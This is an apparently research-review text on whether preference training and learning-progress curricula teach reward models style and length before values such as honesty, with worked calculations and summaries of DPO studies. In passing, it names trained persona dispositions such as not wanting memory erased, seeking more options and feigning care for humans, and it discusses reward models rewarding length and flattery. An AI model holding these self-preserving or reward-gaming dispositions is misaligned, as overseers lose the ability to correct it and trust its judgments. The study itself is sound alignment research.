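These experiments measured which features networks relied on after training, whereas a learning-progress curriculum responds to how fast a network learns. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) connects the two by defining a feature's availability through the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes a network's output on others. A feature is more available the better it lines up with the kernel's leading patterns, which networks learn fastest.

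Studies that follow networks during training give more direct evidence on order. *Position* (2026) reviews them and reports that networks first learn differences between the averages of the classes, then how inputs vary together, and only later more intricate patterns. Early in training, language models' predictions follow the frequencies of single words and pairs of adjacent words. *Position* also raises the possibility that networks learn simple patterns first only because those patterns are common. In that case, developers could help a model learn honesty faster by adding honesty pairs, and a curriculum that samples fewer of them would slow this learning down.

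A falling loss also does not show which feature a model has learned. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) points out that a language model can often predict the same text from a familiar phrase, a stylistic cue or its meaning. The loss drops as soon as the model learns any of these. The paper's remedy is nearly the reverse of a learning-progress curriculum. It trains a small model briefly to find the examples that contain an easy feature, then gives the main model more of the examples that don't.

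### The amount of data and the design of the network

Simplicity bias need not be permanent. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice of feature by the minimum description length principle, which also underlies the complexity gains of Graves and colleagues. The total cost, in bits, of relying on a feature is

L + N · D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe a model that uses the feature, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of extra bits per label caused by that model's imperfect predictions. A simple feature has a low L, and a more predictive feature has a low D. The complex feature becomes the cheaper choice once

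N > (L(complex) − L(simple)) / (D(simple) − D(complex))

Suppose a model that judges honesty takes 10,000 more bits to describe than one that measures length, but saves 0.2 bits per label. With these invented numbers, the switch from measuring length to judging honesty would come at 50,000 examples. Noisy honesty labels would reduce the saving, so the switch would require more examples.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as below or above 5. The digits' color was a simple but unreliable clue. Networks trained on few examples relied on color, while those trained on more relied on shape. Across all their experiments, the predicted and observed points at which networks switched clues had a correlation of 0.976.

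But more data did not always help. In a second set of experiments, the images also contained small watermarks, which were complex but highly predictive in the training data. With enough examples, networks switched from using the digit's shape to using the watermarks, which would be unreliable in a new setting. By analogy, a reward model trained on a very large dataset might learn the quirks of individual annotators, which are complex and predictive but have little to do with honesty.

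This theory has two limitations when applied to curricula. Marty and colleagues estimate L from the extra loss a network incurs before it has learned the feature, so "simple" effectively means "learned from few examples." A developer therefore cannot use the theory to determine in advance whether length or honesty is simpler. They also trained a separate network for each dataset size, so a switch at 50,000 examples is not the same as a switch partway through a single run.

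Their networks started from random weights, while preference training starts from a language model trained on a great deal of text. Marty and colleagues suggest that this pretraining makes complex features easier to learn. A model that already represents the difference between true and false statements may need few examples to start using it. This is one of the better reasons to doubt that results from small image classifiers carry over to preference training.

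Which features a network learns also depends on its design. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. They trained small networks on images that combined a digit with a photograph, either of which could predict the label. With the standard function, ReLU, the networks used only the digit, and their accuracy from the photograph alone was no better than chance (10%). With an activation function optimized for photographs, the networks used the photographs much more.

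The change did not fully remove the bias. After enough training, the networks again relied mainly on the digits. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved that early in training, the units that matter most in a two-layer network line up in a few directions, however wide the network is. For one type of data, they also showed that simplicity bias grows stronger late in training. A feature's influence on a network's behavior can therefore grow or shrink as training continues.

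### Distinguishability in DPO

Im and Li studied learning speed in DPO directly. They used Anthropic's persona dataset, which has 500 statements that fit each persona and 500 that do not. One statement for "agreeableness" is about treating people with kindness and respect. They asked the model whether it would say each statement and trained it to answer "Yes" to those that fit the persona and "No" to the rest.

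A language model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers from which it predicts the next word. For each behavior, Im and Li measured the distance between the average embedding of statements that fit the behavior and the average embedding of those that don't. This distance is the behavior's distinguishability.

They trained Llama-2-7B on five behaviors. From least to most distinguishable, these were:

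1. subscribing to average utilitarianism
2. being okay with building an AI with different goals to accomplish its task
3. wanting to increase its options
4. not wanting its memory erased
5. subscribing to Buddhism

The loss fell faster for more distinguishable behaviors. This was true both when training only the model's output layer and when training all of its weights for one pass through the data. When all the weights were trained, the loss on new statements followed the same pattern. Mistral-7B gave similar results.

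The dataset has the same number of statements for every persona, so differences in how often each behavior appeared cannot explain the order in which the model learned them. This makes the result stronger evidence than studies of ordinary text, where simple patterns may also be more common.

The first training step shows why distance matters. Let b be the average embedding of the fitting statements minus the average embedding of the others. At the start of DPO every margin is zero, so all examples have equal weight. If only the output layer is trained, the update is proportional to b, and the average gain on the behavior is proportional to b · b, the square of the behavior's distinguishability. A behavior that is twice as distinguishable therefore gains four times as much from the first step.

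Gradient prediction gain measures the squared size of the gradient, which is proportional to the same quantity. Apart from noise from small batches, a curriculum that used this signal would initially rank the behaviors by distinguishability, so in this setting it would further favor the behaviors that DPO already learns fastest.

### Training several behaviors together

When a model trains on several behaviors at once, the first update is proportional to b̄, the average of their b vectors. Im and Li define the priority level of behavior i as

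P(i) = (b̄ · b(i)) / (‖b̄‖ ‖b*‖)

where b* is the longest of the b vectors. The priority level is proportional to how much behavior i gains from the shared first step. It depends on the behavior's own distinguishability and on whether its vector points in the same direction as the others.

To test the formula, they trained Llama-2-7B on pairs of behaviors. For one pair with a large gap in priority, "risk seeking" and "acts like it wants to help humans but does not care about that," the loss fell much faster on the higher-priority behavior. The two losses stayed close together for a pair with a small gap, "desire to influence world" and "subscribes to Islam." Both results held when they trained all the weights, and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern with other pairs.

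By the same formula, if a curriculum samples behaviors unequally, the first update follows a weighted average of the b vectors instead of a plain one. Suppose a style behavior has a vector of length 4 and an honesty behavior has one of length 1. These lengths are invented, and whether style really has the longer vector is an open question. The table gives the resulting priority of honesty and its gain from the first step, in arbitrary units.

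| Directions of the two vectors | Priority of honesty, equal draws | Gain on honesty, equal draws | Gain on honesty, 90% of draws from style |
|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Partly aligned (cosine 0.8) | 0.22 | 2.10 | 2.98 |
| Partly opposed (cosine −0.8) | −0.17 | −1.10 | −2.78 |

If the style and honesty vectors are at right angles, sampling mostly style examples cuts the gain on honesty to a fifth. If they are partly aligned, favoring style increases the gain on honesty, because the style examples move the weights further in a shared direction. If they are partly opposed, the first step makes honesty worse, and favoring style makes it worse still.

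The harm from a curriculum therefore depends on direction as well as distance. In the aligned case, the gain comes from a direction that honesty shares with style, so it could disappear on test cases where the honest response is the plain one.

### What the theorems guarantee

Im and Li's first theorem is often the one that matters least for the worry. Theorem 4.1 states that after t steps of DPO, the weights of the output layer have changed by at most

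6β′ηt · d^(Δ − 1/2)

where d is the number of entries in an embedding, d^Δ stands for the distinguishability, η is the learning rate, and β′ is a rescaled version of DPO's β. This upper limit is higher for more distinguishable behaviors, but nothing in it forces the weights to change that much. A highly distinguishable behavior could learn slowly without violating the theorem.

Theorem 4.2 guarantees that if the embeddings in each group lie close to their average, the model's boundary between "Yes" and "No" turns toward a nearly optimal direction at a rate at least proportional to distinguishability.

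The proofs give only loose bounds: each step changes the weights for "Yes" by between 1/16 and 3 times β′η · d^(Δ − 1/2). These bounds differ by a factor of 48, so they alone can be used to tell which of two behaviors changes the weights faster only if one is more than 48 times as distinguishable as the other. The evidence for a finer ordering comes from the first-step calculation and the experiments, in which the measured weight changes grew faster for more distinguishable behaviors.

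The guarantee also covers only a limited number of steps, and that number is smaller for more distinguishable behaviors. At the maximum number of steps, distinguishability cancels out of the formula, so the guaranteed improvement is the same for every behavior if the other constants are fixed. The theorem therefore supports the claim that more distinguishable behaviors improve sooner, but it does not imply that they end up better learned.

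All three of Im and Li's theorems concern training the output layer alone, so the evidence for training the whole model is experimental. In those experiments, DPO increased distinguishability during training by moving the embeddings of the two groups of statements farther apart. When Im and Li then reversed the labels, the trained model unlearned its behavior faster than an untrained model learned the reversed behavior. They found the same speed-up with HH-RLHF, a dataset of ordinary response pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, where the reversed training mostly undid the original training within 100 steps. This experiment tested how easily a model unlearns preferences, but it did not compare the features within the pairs.

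### From opinions to style

The persona experiments do not compare the learning of style with the learning of values, because the two possible answers, "Yes" and "No," do not differ in length, format or warmth. All the behaviors are beliefs, opinions or dispositions, and some were learned quickly. A model's wish to keep its memory, which is important for alignment, was the second most distinguishable of the five behaviors.

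Applying the result to the length and honesty pairs further requires assuming that embeddings of long and short responses lie farther apart than embeddings of honest and dishonest ones. It also requires assuming that a result about one-word answers holds for responses of several hundred words, where DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the words. In the persona task, the differences that matter are in the prompt, whereas an ordinary preference pair has different responses to the same prompt.

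Both assumptions are plausible, and a developer could check the first before training by comparing the distances in a bucket of length pairs with those in a bucket of honesty pairs. But a large language model may represent honesty distinctly even though human readers find it subtle. Until someone measures this, "DPO learns style before values" remains an inference from Im and Li's work.

### Following values through training

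*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how models' values change during training by asking them 550 questions at many points in the process. The questions covered 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and another model classified the stance of each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Most of the change in the models' stances came before preference training, when they learned from example answers. In one case, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and nearly peaked within the first 9% of that stage. DPO on UltraFeedback then changed the probability of any stance by at most 0.13 on the three topics reported. These smaller shifts also came early, nearly reaching their full size within the first 14% to 28% of DPO training.

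Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effect to the data, in which the chosen and rejected responses expressed almost the same values. When they built pairs with a clear difference in values, preference training did change the models' stances. A value-laden bucket might therefore show little learning progress because its pairs contain little information about values, even if those values are easy to learn. Sampling such a bucket more often would not help much.

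Some of reward models' value-related judgments also seem to form early in training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared how reward models built on Llama and Gemma ranked words related to agency, such as "choice," and communion, such as "families." The rankings stabilized about a third of the way through training, and the gap between the two models never closed. Part of what looks like a value learned in preference training may therefore come from the base model.

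These results count against the simple view that models learn style first and values late. They do not refute the worry that easy features are learned before those that matter for alignment. A stance on immigration or a liking for certain words is easier to detect than a false compliment, and the relevant comparison is with when the model learns length or format in the same training run.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) identifies what a model could learn from a preference dataset, but not when the model learns it. It uses features inside a language model to find concepts that separate chosen from rejected responses. In Dolci, an open preference dataset, it found signals that led to excessive styling, sycophancy and weaker resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Some of these are surface features and others concern values, so applying the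 method at successive points in training could show which appear first.

RM-Bench would allow a simpler test. If a reward model learns style before content, its accuracy should rise early in training on Easy comparisons but drop below 50% on Hard ones, where the wrong answer has the richer style. If it learns content first, accuracy on both should rise together, and any gap between them should appear later.

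## Whether the early advantage of surface features lasts

If a model learns style before values, the harm depends on whether style's lead fades with further training or persists. A small calculation shows when a learning-progress curriculum moves on from style and when it does not.

### Two buckets

This example uses invented numbers. A reward model gives each response the score

r = (style weight) · style + (value weight) · value

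and both weights start at zero. The pairs in bucket A differ only in style. The chosen response has 2 more units of style than the rejected one in 80% of them, and 2 fewer in the other 20%. The pairs in bucket B differ only in value, and the chosen response always has 0.5 units more.

Each pair contributes σ(−margin) times its difference in a feature to the update of that feature's weight. At the start, every margin is zero, so σ is 0.5 and the average contribution is 0.5 · (0.8 · 2 − 0.2 · 2) = 0.6 in A and 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 in B. True progress per unit of step size is the square of the average contribution, which is 0.36 for A and 0.0625 for B. A sampler that always picks the bucket with more progress therefore starts with A, the style bucket.

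The average push in A is 2 · (0.8 − σ(2 · style weight)), so it shrinks as the style weight grows. A falls behind B once the weight passes about 0.37. At 0.69, the model gives the more styled response an 80% chance of winning, which is correct, so the average push in A is zero and the model learns nothing more from it.

| Style weight | True progress on A | Prediction gain on A, one pair at a time | Either measure on B, before any training on it |
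|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.0625 |
| 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.0625 |
| 0.69 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.0625 |

With a step size of 0.01, the sampler shifts to B after about 92 steps. From then on, it draws from the two buckets at rates that keep progress on them equal, and B soon gets most of the draws. After about 200 steps, the model has trained on B as often as it would have under random sampling. The margin on B reaches 2 after about 3,600 steps, by which point B has received 92% of all draws. Random sampling takes about 6,700 steps to reach the same margin.

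The more important test is a pair in which style and value conflict. Suppose the honest response has 0.5 more units of value but 2 fewer units of style. The model ranks the honest response first only when the value weight is more than four times the style weight. This takes about 1,270 steps with the sampler and about 3,500 with random sampling. In this example the curriculum starts with style, but the model still learns to prefer the honest response sooner, because the labels in B are clean and the model can keep learning from them long after A is exhausted.

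A real sampler would switch more slowly because it estimates progress from noisy batches and changes its probabilities gradually. If training stopped within the first 92 steps, the model would have learned nothing about value. With random sampling, it would have learned little by then either, giving the better response in B a 51% chance of winning.

### How a sampler gets stuck

Self-prediction gain is an unbiased estimate of true progress, so a sampler that uses it moves on from A. Prediction gain also rises with the variance of the gradient. At a style weight of 0.69, the gradients from A's pairs average to zero, but each pair's gradient is still nonzero, and training on one pair at a time gives a prediction gain of 0.64. That is ten times the gain from B, so a sampler that uses prediction gain stays with A even though the model has nothing left to learn from it.

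Larger batches weaken this lock-in. With N pairs in a batch, A's progress is 0.64/N, which drops below 0.0625 once N reaches 11. At that size the sampler switches to B but soon returns to A, because B's progress falls as the model learns from it. With batches of 128, the sampler chooses B until the margin on B reaches 1.8, when the model gives the better response an 86% chance of winning.

Noisy value labels make the lock-in much harder to escape. Suppose only 60% of the labels in B follow the value feature and the rest contradict it. The average push in B falls from 0.25 to 0.05, so its initial progress is 0.0025, or 1/144 of A's. With self-prediction gain, the sampler still reaches B, but after about 300 steps instead of 92, and only if it can distinguish such a small gain from zero. With prediction gain, B scores 0.0025 + 0.06/N while the exhausted bucket A scores 0.64/N, so the sampler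 stays with A unless batches contain more than 232 pairs.

Prediction gain favors style pairs here because the style differences are four times as large as the value differences and produce more gradient variance. Disagreement among annotators could in principle make it favor value pairs instead. In real preference data, which bucket benefits depends on both the size of the differences and how often annotators disagree.

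In the noisy version, too, the curriculum may have little effect on the final result. With 60% agreement, the value weight stops growing at 0.81. Even after unlimited training, the conflict pair has a margin of 0.5 · 0.81 − 2 · 0.69, or about −1, so the model ranks the dishonest response first under any sampling rule that covers both buckets. Better labels would correct this ranking.

### When style and value agree in the same pair

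Real pairs often differ in several features at once. Suppose a pair in B also has a style difference of 2 in favor of the chosen response. Before training, the gradient on the value weight from this pair has magnitude 0.25. If the model has already learned a style weight of 0.69, it ranks the pair correctly by style alone, with a margin of 1.39, and the gradient magnitude drops to 0.10.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes this mechanism in neural networks. Once a network gets an example right using a feature it learned quickly, that example contributes little to the gradient, so the network may never learn slower features. In one demonstration, a small shift in the training points made two classes separable along the horizontal axis alone, and the network stopped using the vertical axis.

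In this example, the value weight still grows, but more slowly. Pairs in which style opposes value have the opposite effect. Once the model has learned style, each such pair pushes on the value weight with a force of 0.40, up from 0.25. If style agrees with value in half of the pairs and opposes it in the rest, the average push is still 0.25. Learning style first therefore slows the learning of values only when the two usually agree, and the pairs in which they disagree are the most useful for correcting this.

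The progress signal for such a bucket can also be misleading. If every pair in the bucket favors the chosen response by 2 units of style and 0.5 units of value, style accounts for 16/17 of the initial progress. The sampler may then draw many honesty pairs while the model learns mostly style from them.

### How quickly a model drops a shortcut

In some settings, a model learns to rely less on a spurious feature without intervention. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) derives exactly how a linear classifier learns when a spurious feature alone classifies 90% of the examples correctly. The classifier first relies on that feature almost completely, then relies on it less and ends up very close to the true rule. The first phase is short because the two groups of examples lie far apart compared with the spread within each group. By the paper's formulas, learning the true rule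 takes about 160 times as long as learning the spurious feature.

Their classifier saw a new example at every step, and a single linear rule could label every example correctly. Neither is true of most preference datasets. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports a less encouraging result for neural networks, which did not forget spurious features even after fully learning the core ones. The networks formed separate subnetworks for the two kinds of feature, so learning one did not require unlearning the other. They also learned the core features more slowly when the spurious features were simpler or more strongly correlated with the label.

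Even a linear model can take so long to drop a shortcut that the shortcut lasts in practice. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied a task in which one feature always predicts the label and a spurious feature agrees with the label with probability p. With unlimited training, the classifier would ignore the spurious feature. But the first steps increase its weight in proportion to 2p − 1, and gradients then shrink as the loss falls, so later steps do little to reduce it. The influence of the spurious feature relative to the reliable one fades only as 1/ln t, where t is training time. It falls to half its step-100 value at about step 10,000, and to a quarter at about step 100 million.

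They also tested what happens when some examples appear more often, which is close to what a sampler does. They started with a balanced set of images in which an added spurious feature agreed with the label half of the time, then duplicated the images in which it agreed until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Networks trained on the second set relied more on the spurious feature, although both sets contained the same distinct images. A curriculum that repeatedly draws pairs in which length agrees with the label could have the same effect.

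Nagarajan and colleagues found a second cause, which more training does not remove. A classifier can use the spurious feature for most of the data and fit the exceptions individually. When exceptions are rare, this takes smaller weights than learning the reliable feature for every example, and gradient descent favors solutions with small weights. This could explain why the reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues studied tended to memorize pairs that break the longer-is-better rule. Duplicating examples does not change this cause, but filtering out hard pairs might strengthen it if the hard pairs are the exceptions.

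### Spurious features with unlimited data

The effects described so far come from the path that training takes. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) studied where DPO ends up when it has unlimited data and trains until it stops changing. They assumed that the score is linear in a set of features, as in the two-bucket example, and that margins stay small. They divided the features into causal ones, which determine a response's true quality, and spurious ones.

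For one feature of each kind, their result reduces to

style weight = (2/β) · [q(value) · m(style) − k · m(value)] / [q(value) · q(style) − k²]

where m is the average difference between chosen and rejected responses in a feature, q is the average squared difference, and k is the average product of the style difference and the value difference. The formula contains two channels through which style can acquire weight:

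- **Mean spurious bias.** If chosen responses have more style on average, m(style) is positive and the model learns to reward style. This happens even if style and value differences are uncorrelated.
- **Leakage through correlation.** If style and value differences go together, k is not zero, and the value feature affects the weight on style. This happens even if chosen and rejected responses have the same amount of style on average.

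The second term has a minus sign, so leakage does not always increase a model's preference for style. If m(style) is zero while k and m(value) are positive, the model learns to penalize style.

For the two buckets with β = 1, the formula gives a style weight of 0.6, reasonably close to the exact 0.69. It gives a value weight of 4, but the exact weight grows without limit because the labels in B are perfectly consistent. The approximation is therefore good for noisy features with small margins but poor for clean ones.

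Moya and colleagues prove that if either channel is open, the final style weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning that it is zero only if the terms cancel exactly. They do cancel in one important case, when annotators follow a Bradley-Terry model based on value alone and the reward model can read value accurately. With unlimited data, logistic regression then recovers the annotators' true weights, including a weight of zero on style.

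Style keeps its weight only if it helps predict the label beyond what the model can already infer from value. If the style feature is length and the value is honesty, this could happen in at least two ways. Annotators may reward length for its own sake, or the model may detect honesty so poorly that length adds evidence about which response is better. The second problem could shrink as the model's representation of honesty improves, but the first would remain.

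Moya and colleagues ran a version of the exceptional case, with labels that depended only on the causal features. In that setting, the early advantage of spurious features faded slowly. The weight on them rose too high and then drifted down, but after 15,000 steps it was still above the level that the theory predicted for the end of training. Moya and colleagues note that margins had by then grown too large for the approximation to hold.

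### What more data can and cannot fix

Weight on spurious features such as style does no harm as long as style keeps its usual relationship to quality. If that relationship changes after training, performance drops. Moya and colleagues divide this drop into two parts. One comes from having a limited number of training pairs and shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. The other comes from the weight on spurious features, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it.

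They tested this with a small neural network that had to recover quality from a scrambled mixture of features. When they reversed the spurious correlation at test time, accuracy was about 25%, and it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The main shortcut feature tracked quality with much less noise than the causal features did, so it gave the network useful information during training. This fits the condition that a spurious feature keeps its weight only if it adds information.

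They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on 5,000 invented choices between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as street number, lobby size and number of employees, had no effect on quality but correlated with it almost perfectly in training. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time on data like the training data, 74% when the correlation was absent, and 64% when it was reversed.

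The model did better than chance even in the reversed test, so it had learned a good deal about the features that mattered. The correlation of 0.99 was far stronger than the link between length and preference in ordinary data. The experiment used no curriculum, so its results show how much DPO can make a model rely on spurious features without one. As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding randomly labeled pairs of equally good responses, which changes the training data but not its order.

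### When order matters and when weighting does

In a convex model, where training can't get stuck anywhere worse than the best solution, the order of the data stops mattering if training continues to convergence. Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, showed this for a model trained on successive slices of data. A small penalty on large weights ensures that the loss has a single minimum, so the final result depends only on the last slice. A curriculum that ends with all the data at its natural proportions therefore reaches the same result as random sampling, but this doesn't generally hold if the last slice contains only the hard pairs.

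When each example appeared only once, order mainly affected the speed of learning. Saglietti and colleagues also gave earlier slices a lasting effect by adding a penalty that kept the weights close to those from the previous phase. In DPO, resetting the reference model at the start of each curriculum stage should work similarly, because training would then penalize the model for moving away from what it learned in the previous stage.

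A sampler that never returns to natural proportions changes how much each bucket counts, as well as the order of the data. This can change the final result even in a convex model, but only if the buckets affect the same model weight. Buckets A and B do not, since one affects only the style weight and the other only the value weight.

Suppose a bucket C also contains pairs that differ by 2 units of style, but annotators chose the more styled response in only 40% of them. If the dataset has nine pairs from A for every pair from C, random sampling settles at a style weight of 0.58. A sampler that follows true progress settles at 0.20, where the two buckets push the weight equally hard in opposite directions, so the curriculum permanently weakens the model's preference for style. If C is instead the larger bucket by nine to one, random sampling settles at −0.12 and the sampler still settles at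 0.20, so the curriculum strengthens the preference for style. Compared with random sampling, the sampler gives the rarer bucket more influence on the final weight and the more common bucket less.

In large networks, even weighting can lose its effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs while giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training but made little difference after 1,000 passes through the data. They found a similar pattern when they trained BERT to recognize paraphrases. A network that can fit every training example does not have to trade mistakes on one class against mistakes on another. Penalizing large parameter values in the network restored some of the effect of weighting.

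Theory supports part of this. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) finds that when a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, weights affect how fast it converges. When it can't, the final result can depend on the weights. In small synthetic experiments, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) finds that the effect of weighting depended on whether the model had the right form for the data. A reward model that can represent length but not honesty would have the wrong form.

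These results seem to conflict with the duplication experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, in which changing how often images appeared did affect the trained networks, but the two studies measured different things. Byrd and Lipton mostly looked at how often a network predicted each class, while Nagarajan and colleagues changed the spurious feature at test time. Networks that make similar predictions on ordinary data can still rely on a shortcut to different degrees.

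### Short runs and deep networks

Preference training usually makes far fewer passes through the data than the 1,000 after which Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of weighting disappear, so an effect that would eventually fade may still be present when training ends. Developers also commonly lower the learning rate during a run. If it falls linearly to zero, the second half of the steps accounts for only a quarter of the learning rate summed over all steps. Honesty pairs that a curriculum leaves until late would then change the model less than the style pairs before them, even if both were drawn equally often.

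Deep networks can also retain the effects of early training in ways that convex models cannot. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, 2017) found that some temporary defects in the training images permanently impaired a network's performance if they occurred early in training. Turning the images upside down for a time did no lasting harm, because it left their low-level statistics unchanged. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found that much simpler networks are also sensitive to early defects, and that this sensitivity increases with depth.

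Some of this damage may come from the training schedule. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the original experiment and found that resetting the learning rate after the defective phase almost closed the gap with a network trained on clean data throughout. A developer worried about a lasting style bias could try resetting the learning rate when a curriculum moves to harder pairs. But all these networks started from random weights rather than from a pretrained language model, and an early run of length pairs is a much milder defect than blurred images.

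Studies of language-model pretraining suggest that the order of training data can have lasting, but often small, effects. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), models trained on a selected set of texts from easy to hard did better than models trained on the same texts in shuffled order. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) compared three orders of the same warm-up data and found overall perplexities, a measure of prediction error, between 7.67 and 7.70. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), ordering texts by the variety of their verbs raised accuracy on one kind of grammatical test by about 9 percentage points, averaged across model sizes. The gains were largest in models with 14 million to 70 million parameters, and the largest model, with 410 million, had no gain.

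## What easy pairs contain: length, format and tone

A curriculum that favors quickly learned pairs favors surface features only if those pairs are rich in them. The most direct evidence that they are comes from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which tracked individual preference pairs while reward models trained on them. Those reward models are now old. Length has much less effect on newer models' scores, but flattery and a confident tone still influence them.

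### Three datasets and the length heuristic

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models with seven billion parameters on three datasets about helpfulness:

- WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of long answers to open-ended questions, with labels from human annotators.
- Stack has pairs of answers from the StackExchange technical forums. The researchers used 100,000 of them and took the answer with more upvotes as the preferred one.
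- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of assistant replies written by a language model. Prompts steered the model toward a helpful or an unhelpful reply, and the labels follow the prompts.

The length heuristic, which always predicts that the longer response is preferred, is right for 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. The reward models were right for 61.5%, 70% and 80% of new pairs, so they had learned more than length.

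Their scores still correlated strongly with response length. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

### How much of the reward gain came from length

The researchers then used these reward models to train language models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Average response length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

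To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, they grouped the responses from before and after training by length, in bands 20 tokens wide. They measured how much the average reward rose within each band, then averaged these rises, giving more weight to bands with more responses. A model that only switched to longer responses would raise its overall reward without raising it within any band.

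| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bands | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is probably too low, because responses from before and after training differed so much in length that few bands contained both. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. The 53% for Stack may be high because its responses were already near the maximum length and could not gain much by getting longer.

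In another test, the researchers replaced the learned reward with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. They had language models compare the results with responses from before PPO. Models trained on the length formula won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, against 58% for models trained on the learned reward. The figures were 64% against 63% on RLCD and 59% against 58% on Stack.

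The learned rewards may still have captured more than length. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though those responses were longer than the length-trained model's (141 tokens against 118). Without the KL penalty, length training won just 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the model has to lengthen its answers by adding description. The judges may also have favored length. The test does show that a common evaluation could barely distinguish a learned reward from a rule based on length.

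### Which pairs the reward models learned

To see where the length bias came from, Singhal and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes through its data and recorded the margin on every training pair after each pass. They left out the first pass, which was noisy, and called the average margin over the other four the model's confidence on the pair. This confidence is negative if the model usually ranks the pair wrongly.

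For most pairs, the models' confidence was close to zero and hardly changed from pass to pass, so they had learned little from most of their data.

The researchers then grouped the pairs by confidence and found that the length heuristic's accuracy rose steadily with confidence. The longer response was usually the preferred one where the model was confidently right. Where it was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer response over the shorter one that annotators preferred. The pattern was strongest on WebGPT, where the heuristic is least accurate overall.

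This confidence is far higher than the heuristic's accuracy justifies. If a model's only input were which WebGPT response was longer, its best margin would be ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. A margin of 1 in favor of every longer response would give an average loss of 0.76, worse than the 0.69 from a margin of 0 on every pair.

This is the closest existing evidence for the claim that easily learned pairs are rich in surface features, but it has two gaps. The researchers averaged over later passes, so the result shows which pairs the models eventually learned, not which they learned first. This matters because developers often stop after one or two passes. The result is also a correlation. The longer answer in an easy pair may have won because it explained more, and the model may have learned to favor the explanation rather than the word count.

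A learning-progress curriculum could neglect or favor these pairs, depending on its signal. Suppose a developer sorts pairs into two buckets by whether the longer or the shorter response won. As the model comes to rely on length, the loss falls in the first bucket and rises in the second. A sampler that follows each bucket's loss over time would therefore neglect the second bucket, which holds the pairs that could correct the model. A sampler that uses self-prediction gain could instead favor that bucket, because pairs the model gets confidently wrong produce large gradients that push in a similar direction. This study presented its data in random order, so both predictions are untested.

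### Removing easy pairs and balancing lengths

If easy pairs teach a model to rely on length, training on the others might seem to be the cure. Singhal and colleagues tried this along with two other changes to the training data:

- Low-confidence training kept about half of the data, the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence.
- Length balancing dropped pairs until the longer response won as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference.
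- Random pairing added 25% more data, in which a response to the right prompt counted as better than a response to some other prompt.

The table gives each reward model's accuracy on new pairs, followed by the correlation between length and score.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Low-confidence pairs | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
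| Balanced lengths | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairing added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Low-confidence training reduced the correlation only slightly on WebGPT and RLCD. The drop was larger on Stack, but accuracy there fell to 59.5%, about what the length heuristic achieves alone. When the researchers removed the easiest RLCD pairs, confidence on the rest clustered even more tightly around zero, as it had on WebGPT. They interpret strong length bias as a sign that the model cannot find clear patterns in most of its data. If they are right, the easy pairs also teach useful things, and a curriculum that skips them could make the bias worse.

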